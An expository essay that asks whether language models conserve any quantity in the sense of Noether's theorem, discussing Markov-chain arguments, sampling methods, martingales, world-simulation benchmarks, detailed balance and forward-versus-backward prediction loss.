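The mathematician Emmy Noether explained in 1918 where many of the conserved quantities in physics come from. Her theorem applies to systems that have a Lagrangian, which in simple mechanical cases is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Adding up the Lagrangian over time gives a number called the action. The path that the system takes is one where very small changes to the path leave the action practically unchanged. For an object with position x and velocity v, this requirement becomes an equation of motion:

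d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

For a puck of mass m on smooth ice, the Lagrangian is L = ½mv². This doesn't depend on the position x, so the right side of the Euler–Lagrange equation, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, is zero, and the momentum ∂L/∂v = mv never changes. Shifting the whole scene in x leaves L unchanged, and conservation of momentum follows from this symmetry. Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of this kind has a corresponding conserved quantity. Symmetry under rotation gives conservation of angular momentum, and symmetry under shifts in time gives conservation of energy.

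A law can stay the same over time without conserving anything. A pendulum swinging in treacle obeys an unchanging law, yet it soon loses its energy to friction. The Game of Life also has an unchanging rule, and the number of live cells can rise or fall. A base model likewise applies the same rule at every step. This resembles the symmetry behind conservation of energy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model conserves anything.

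Text generation also fails to meet the other requirements of Noether's theorem. It has no known Lagrangian, and one prompt leads to many rollouts rather than a single path determined by the action. The theorem also requires continuous symmetries, which allow shifts as small as we like, but text can only shift by whole tokens.

Baez and Fong (2012), in *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes*, proved a version that needs no Lagrangian and also covers random processes with discrete steps. They consider an observable O, which gives each state a number. In their theorem, O is conserved exactly when the expected values of both O and O² stay constant from every starting point. To see why, let O be the present value and O′ the value after one random step. The average squared change is:

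E[(O′ − O)²] = E[O′²] − 2 × O × E[O′] + O² = O² − 2O² + O² = 0

The squared change in O is never negative, so if its average is zero, every possible step leaves O unchanged. O therefore has the same value in any two states connected by a chain of possible steps. Finding the conserved quantities of a random process means finding which states are connected.

For a quantity to be conserved in a random process, its expected value and the expected value of its square must both stay constant. Suppose a gambler bets their only coin on a fair toss and ends up with either two coins or none. The expected number of coins stays at one, but the actual number always changes, and the expected square rises from one to two.

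### Why a conserved function has to be constant

A random process can still conserve a quantity. Nobody can predict when a carbon-14 atom will decay, but the total electric charge is the same before and after. The nucleus gains one unit of positive charge and emits an electron with one unit of negative charge. Charge is conserved because any decay that would change the total has a probability of zero.

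A language model normally gives no token a probability of zero. The last stage of the network turns scores into probabilities with the same formula that computes the attention weights, and that formula never gives exactly zero. Even an absurd next word therefore has some chance, perhaps one in a trillion.

Now suppose that f is a conserved function of the text. In the toy model with three tokens, the loop can add any of them to the prompt "sun", so:

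f(sun) = f(sun sun) = f(sun rain) = f(sun fog)

The same reasoning applies at every later step, so f can depend only on the prompt, not on any token the loop adds. The first word of the text is a conserved function in this sense, but only because the text still contains its beginning.

Even this function disappears once the text outgrows the context window. Each step then adds a token at one end and drops one at the other. Suppose the window holds two tokens and currently contains "sun rain". If the loop draws "fog" twice, the window becomes "rain fog" and then "fog fog". In the same way, a window of K tokens can turn into any other in K steps if the loop draws the new window's tokens in order. Every step has a positive probability, so f has the same value for all full windows and carries no information about the text.

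Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, describe the same structure. A rollout passes through the shorter contexts and never returns to them, while each full window can eventually lead to every other. They also prove that the long-run frequency of each window doesn't depend on the prompt. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same construction for n-gram models, which predict from a short, fixed number of preceding tokens. The corresponding result for these models also requires that every context can eventually lead to every other. An n-gram model based on raw counts may not meet this condition, because it gives zero probability to any sequence absent from its training data.

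The argument rules out exact conservation, but some of the paths it relies on are extremely unlikely. If each token in a 1,024-token window had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of drawing the whole window would be 10⁻¹⁰²⁴⁰. A function could therefore be constant in practice without being exactly conserved.

The language of a text is nearly conserved. If a rollout in French had a 1 in 100,000 chance of switching to another language at each token (an invented figure), about 99% of rollouts would stay in French for 1,000 tokens, but only 37% would for 100,000. How long such a feature lasts must be measured, and it depends on the training text and the sampling settings. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model took 300 steps to lose all trace of its starting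 point. At a temperature of 2, it took 30 steps, and at 0.2 it still retained some trace after a million.

### When the loop leaves out some tokens

If the loop always picks the most likely token, the rollout is deterministic. The number of possible windows is finite, so a long enough rollout must return to an earlier window and then repeat the same cycle forever. The cycle is a conserved function of the window, because every full window in a rollout leads to the same one. One prompt might end in an endless run of "sun" and another in an endless run of "rain". But in general, the only way to find the cycle is to run the loop, whereas energy can be calculated from the current state.

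Many programs sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%. All other tokens get a probability of zero. Rounding error may also reduce the smallest probabilities to zero.

Leaving out tokens produces a conserved function f only if the windows split into groups with no connection between them. Two groups are connected if both can lead to even one common window. For example, if a sonnet and a tax form can both eventually lead to the same window, f must have the same value for both.

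*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that if the process stays at the end-of-text token forever, it can't reach any other state. This is an exception to the rule that every window can lead to every other, but it doesn't create a conserved quantity. If we count "finished" as one state, a quantity f that never changes during generation must have the same value in that state as in every text that can finish, so f is constant again.

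Programmers can also impose conservation. If a chess program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, White will have exactly one king throughout the game. This guarantee comes from the sampling loop, so it would hold even if the network were untrained.

### Conservation on average

Some quantities stay constant in expectation. Suppose 60% of rollouts from the current point in a detective story end with an arrest. The next word has a 25% chance of being "confessed", which would raise the chance of an arrest to 90%. Any other word would lower it to 50%. The expected chance of an arrest after the next word is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50%, which is still 60%.

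Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The probability of a fixed future event under a random process is always a martingale, whether the process is a roulette wheel, a trained network or a network with random parameters. We therefore learn nothing specific about text from this property. The chance of an arrest changes from step to step, as the gambler's number of coins does, and the chance ends at either 0 or 1.

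Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter property that a process can fail. Suppose the prompt records 50 flips of a coin. The general rule compares predictions for the same flip made at different times. The stricter rule compares different flips:

P(flip 51 is heads | first 50 flips) = P(flip 100 is heads | first 50 flips)

The right side averages over all the ways the model could fill in the intervening flips. A process that strictly alternates between heads and tails violates this rule, but any model that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant follows it.

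Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a language model to generate the other 50 results, the model's average prediction shouldn't shift as the invented results accumulate, because they add no evidence.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, against the range expected from Bayes's rule. After 50 coin flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 flips fell outside it more often. With numbers from a bell curve instead of flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on patient records written in words. The tests were fairly lenient, since the researchers kept the continuations short after seeing that longer ones often went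 wrong.

A simulated coin can pass this test and still be unrealistic. The formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted to several models gives recent flips more weight than earlier ones, and its rollouts eventually produce only heads or only tails. But the expected value of its next estimate is γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × old estimate, which equals the old estimate, so the formula obeys the stricter rule exactly.

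### Conservation in the world of the story

Readers of a story expect a cup left on a table to stay there and a murdered butler to stay dead. A base model learns to keep such facts fixed because most writing does, but it also learns from ghost stories, flashbacks and novels whose authors lost track of a character. If the butler later reappears alive, the rollout has still followed the model's rule exactly. Object persistence is a learned tendency whose strength varies with the kind of text.

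In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 could keep track of a small world. They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 text games and tested the model on 2,954 of them. Each prompt listed every object and its properties, gave the player's action, and usually explained the rules of the game. GPT-4 had to produce the next state. For example, if the player turns on a tap above a cup, the tap should be on and the cup fill with water.

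| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy when something should change | Best accuracy when nothing should change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the player's action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| What the environment then does by itself | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both together, with the score | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The last column comes closest to testing conservation. Even in the best setting for the full task, GPT-4 was wrong in about a quarter of the cases where nothing should have changed. Where something should have changed, its errors were concentrated in properties, such as temperature, that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

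Wang and colleagues calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, only 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of ten-step simulations would be correct throughout. This assumes that every step involves a change and that errors are independent. They didn't run GPT-4 for ten steps, since each test started from the correct state. Four of the researchers also made mistakes, averaging 80% on transitions from five games on which GPT-4 did especially poorly.

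These figures describe a 2023 model, GPT-4, that had undergone post-training, so they don't establish a limit on language models in general. *From Word to World* (2025) shifted the focus from predicting the next state to staying consistent over long interactions. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), warns that accurate single steps don't guarantee this consistency, because errors compound. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that ordinary pretraining doesn't ensure reliable predictions over long interactions, though further training on records of actions and their results can improve them.

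A conventional text game stores a cup's location as a variable, which changes only when some line of code changes it. In text generated by a language model, the cup stays put only as long as every relevant token the model samples is consistent with its location.

### A claim of constant energy

Some researchers have looked for conservation in the network's internal activity. Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum–Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*, reported a nearly constant "energy" in 20 models with up to 3 billion parameters. These were ten networks, each in a trained and an untrained version. The energy at one token is:

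E = ½|v|² × 1/p

Here v is the change in the network's internal vector since the previous token, and p is the probability the model assigns to the next token. A large change in the vector or an unlikely next token raises the energy.

Across all tokens, the logarithm of the energy E typically varied by 9.4% of its average in trained models and 2.2% in untrained ones. In trained models, that average is about 9, so the logarithm's spread is about 0.85. The energy itself therefore typically differs from its central value by a factor of e⁰·⁸⁵, or about 2.3, which is too much variation for a good example of conservation.

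The percentage also depends on the units. Multiplying every internal vector by 10 would add ln 100, or 4.6, to each logarithm. The spread would still be 0.85, but the variation would fall from 9.4% to about 6%. Tomaz and colleagues also give a lower figure of 2.3% for trained models, but they explain that energy can move within a text without affecting that figure.

They suggest that the architecture produces conservation and that training partly breaks it. A simpler explanation is that an untrained network gives most tokens similar, low probabilities whatever the text contains, so 1/p varies little. Training makes some tokens easy to predict and others hard, so 1/p varies more.

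Another of their measures gives the opposite result. The average jump in energy from one token to the next was 0.012 in trained models and 0.045 in untrained ones, which would make the trained models steadier. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other results unless they are on a different scale, since the logarithm of 1/p alone typically ranges from 0.2 to 2.5 in trained models.

Tomaz and colleagues propose a Lagrangian by analogy with mechanics, but they don't test whether the network's activity follows the resulting equation of motion. In their proof of conservation, they consider whether a small disturbance at one token changes a total over neighbouring steps. This is different from showing that the energy has the same value at successive steps. The proof also contains a sign error. If we substitute their equation of motion into the last line, the terms add up instead of cancelling.

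### Text in reverse

A film of the planets played backwards would still obey Newton's laws. This symmetry doesn't give a conserved quantity through Noether's theorem, because the theorem requires a symmetry that can vary continuously, and a film can only run forwards or backwards. But it is a striking feature of the basic laws of mechanics, and two groups have looked for something like it in language models.

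Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested a condition from the physics of systems in equilibrium. Imagine a building where people wander between rooms. Under detailed balance, as many people go from the kitchen to the hall each minute as from the hall to the kitchen, and the same is true of every other pair of rooms. If people instead circulate from the kitchen to the hall to the study and back, the number in each room can stay constant, but detailed balance fails. A film of the building would then look different in reverse. In symbols, if π(f) is the long-run share of time spent in state f, the condition is:

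π(f) × P(g | f) = π(g) × P(f | g)

In one experiment, each state was a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. Given WIZARDS, the model might answer BUZZY, which would then become the next prompt. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in about 20,000 attempts. Another experiment used 7,484 mathematical formulas that several models had proposed to fit a set of data.

Detailed balance implies that each state has a potential V, and that the difference in potential between two states fixes the ratio of the probabilities of moving each way:

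ln [P(g | f) / P(f | g)] = V(f) − V(g)

Song and colleagues fitted the potentials and measured the correlation between the two sides. It was 0.77 for the GPT-5 Nano words, 0.92 for the formulas, and 0.58 to 0.84 in three further tasks, compared with 0.37 and 0.43 in two control experiments with meaningless strings of digits. The fitting procedure produces some correlation by itself. After they randomized the transitions, the correlation was still as high as 0.52 in one of the smaller tasks, which had only seven pairs of states to compare.

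The results suggest an approximate regularity, but a fairly simple tendency could produce it. If a model ignored the current word and always drew the next one from a fixed distribution q, then π would equal q and both sides of the condition would be q(f) × q(g), so detailed balance would hold exactly. A model that strongly favours certain words and depends only partly on the prompt would come close. Song and colleagues draw the larger conclusion that models implicitly learn potential functions rather than sets of rules.

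The potential isn't a conserved quantity either. Among the more likely moves between formulas, it fell in 70% of cases and rose in 26%. It behaves more like the height of a ball rolling down a rough hill than like the ball's total energy. In the word experiment, 630 of the 645 words could all be reached from one another, so any conserved function would have to have the same value for all of them. Song and colleagues use a "least action principle" only to find the potentials that best fit the data. Noether's theorem doesn't apply to this principle because it doesn't select a path.

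Detailed balance also fails completely for single tokens. The loop can turn "sun" into "sun rain" but not back. A sliding window doesn't help, because "sun rain" can become "rain fog" in one step but not the reverse. Detailed balance can appear only when the states are whole answers and the program discards the earlier ones.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, asked a different question, which is whether text is equally easy to predict in both directions. In theory it should be. The probability of a two-word text is the same whichever word comes first in the calculation:

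P(first) × P(second | first) = P(second) × P(first | second)

A perfect model would therefore have the same total loss in both directions. This holds even for processes that break detailed balance. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 looks different in reverse, but both versions are perfectly predictable.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with its tokens in reverse order. The English models with 405 million parameters had a loss of 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. For French models of the same size, the difference was 2.65%. Larger models did worse backwards in every language tested. The gap grew with context length and generally with model size, although the smallest English model did slightly better backwards.

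A perfect model would have the same loss in both directions, so the gap must come from what networks can learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues demonstrated one possible cause with a list of prime numbers and their products, much like the one in Yudkowsky's example. A network reading the list forwards has to multiply two primes, while a network reading it backwards has to factor their product. The best possible loss is 17.6 nats per line in both directions, but the forward network reached about 22 and the backward network about 30. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may have a milder version of this imbalance, because people tend to adopt forms of language that are easy to learn forwards.

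In language models, the asymmetry between forward and backward prediction arises because one direction is harder to learn, so a network with unlimited ability wouldn't have it. The arrow of time in physics has a different origin. A broken cup doesn't reassemble itself, even though the laws of physics would allow it, because very few arrangements of its atoms would lead to a whole cup.

### Physics engines also drift

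A defender of the analogy can point out that real physics engines don't conserve energy exactly either. Consider a weight on a spring, in units where its energy is ½(x² + v²). A simple program moves it forward in steps of length h:

new x = x + hv
new v = v − hx

Squaring and adding the new values gives (1 + h²)(x² + v²), so the energy grows at every step. With h = 0.1, it grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. The simulated weight swings wider and wider, although a real one would not. If a program like this still counts as a physics engine, a language model can't be ruled out as one just because it lacks exact conservation.

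This is a fair defence of the comparison with engines, but the engine's drift is an error that programmers can measure and correct. Smaller steps reduce it, but it is better to calculate the new v first and use it to find the new x. The program then conserves x² + v² − hxv exactly, and with h = 0.1 the energy stays within about 5% of a fixed value however long the program runs. Such corrections are possible because the program approximates a law that conserves energy.

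Liu, Sanborn and colleagues studied a network trained on orbits. When planets fell into the sun in its rollouts, the network had failed to preserve quantities that real orbits conserve, and a change in training largely fixed the problem. A base model trained on human writing would have no conserved quantity to preserve even if it predicted that writing perfectly, because an author can change the subject, switch to another language or bring back a character at any point.
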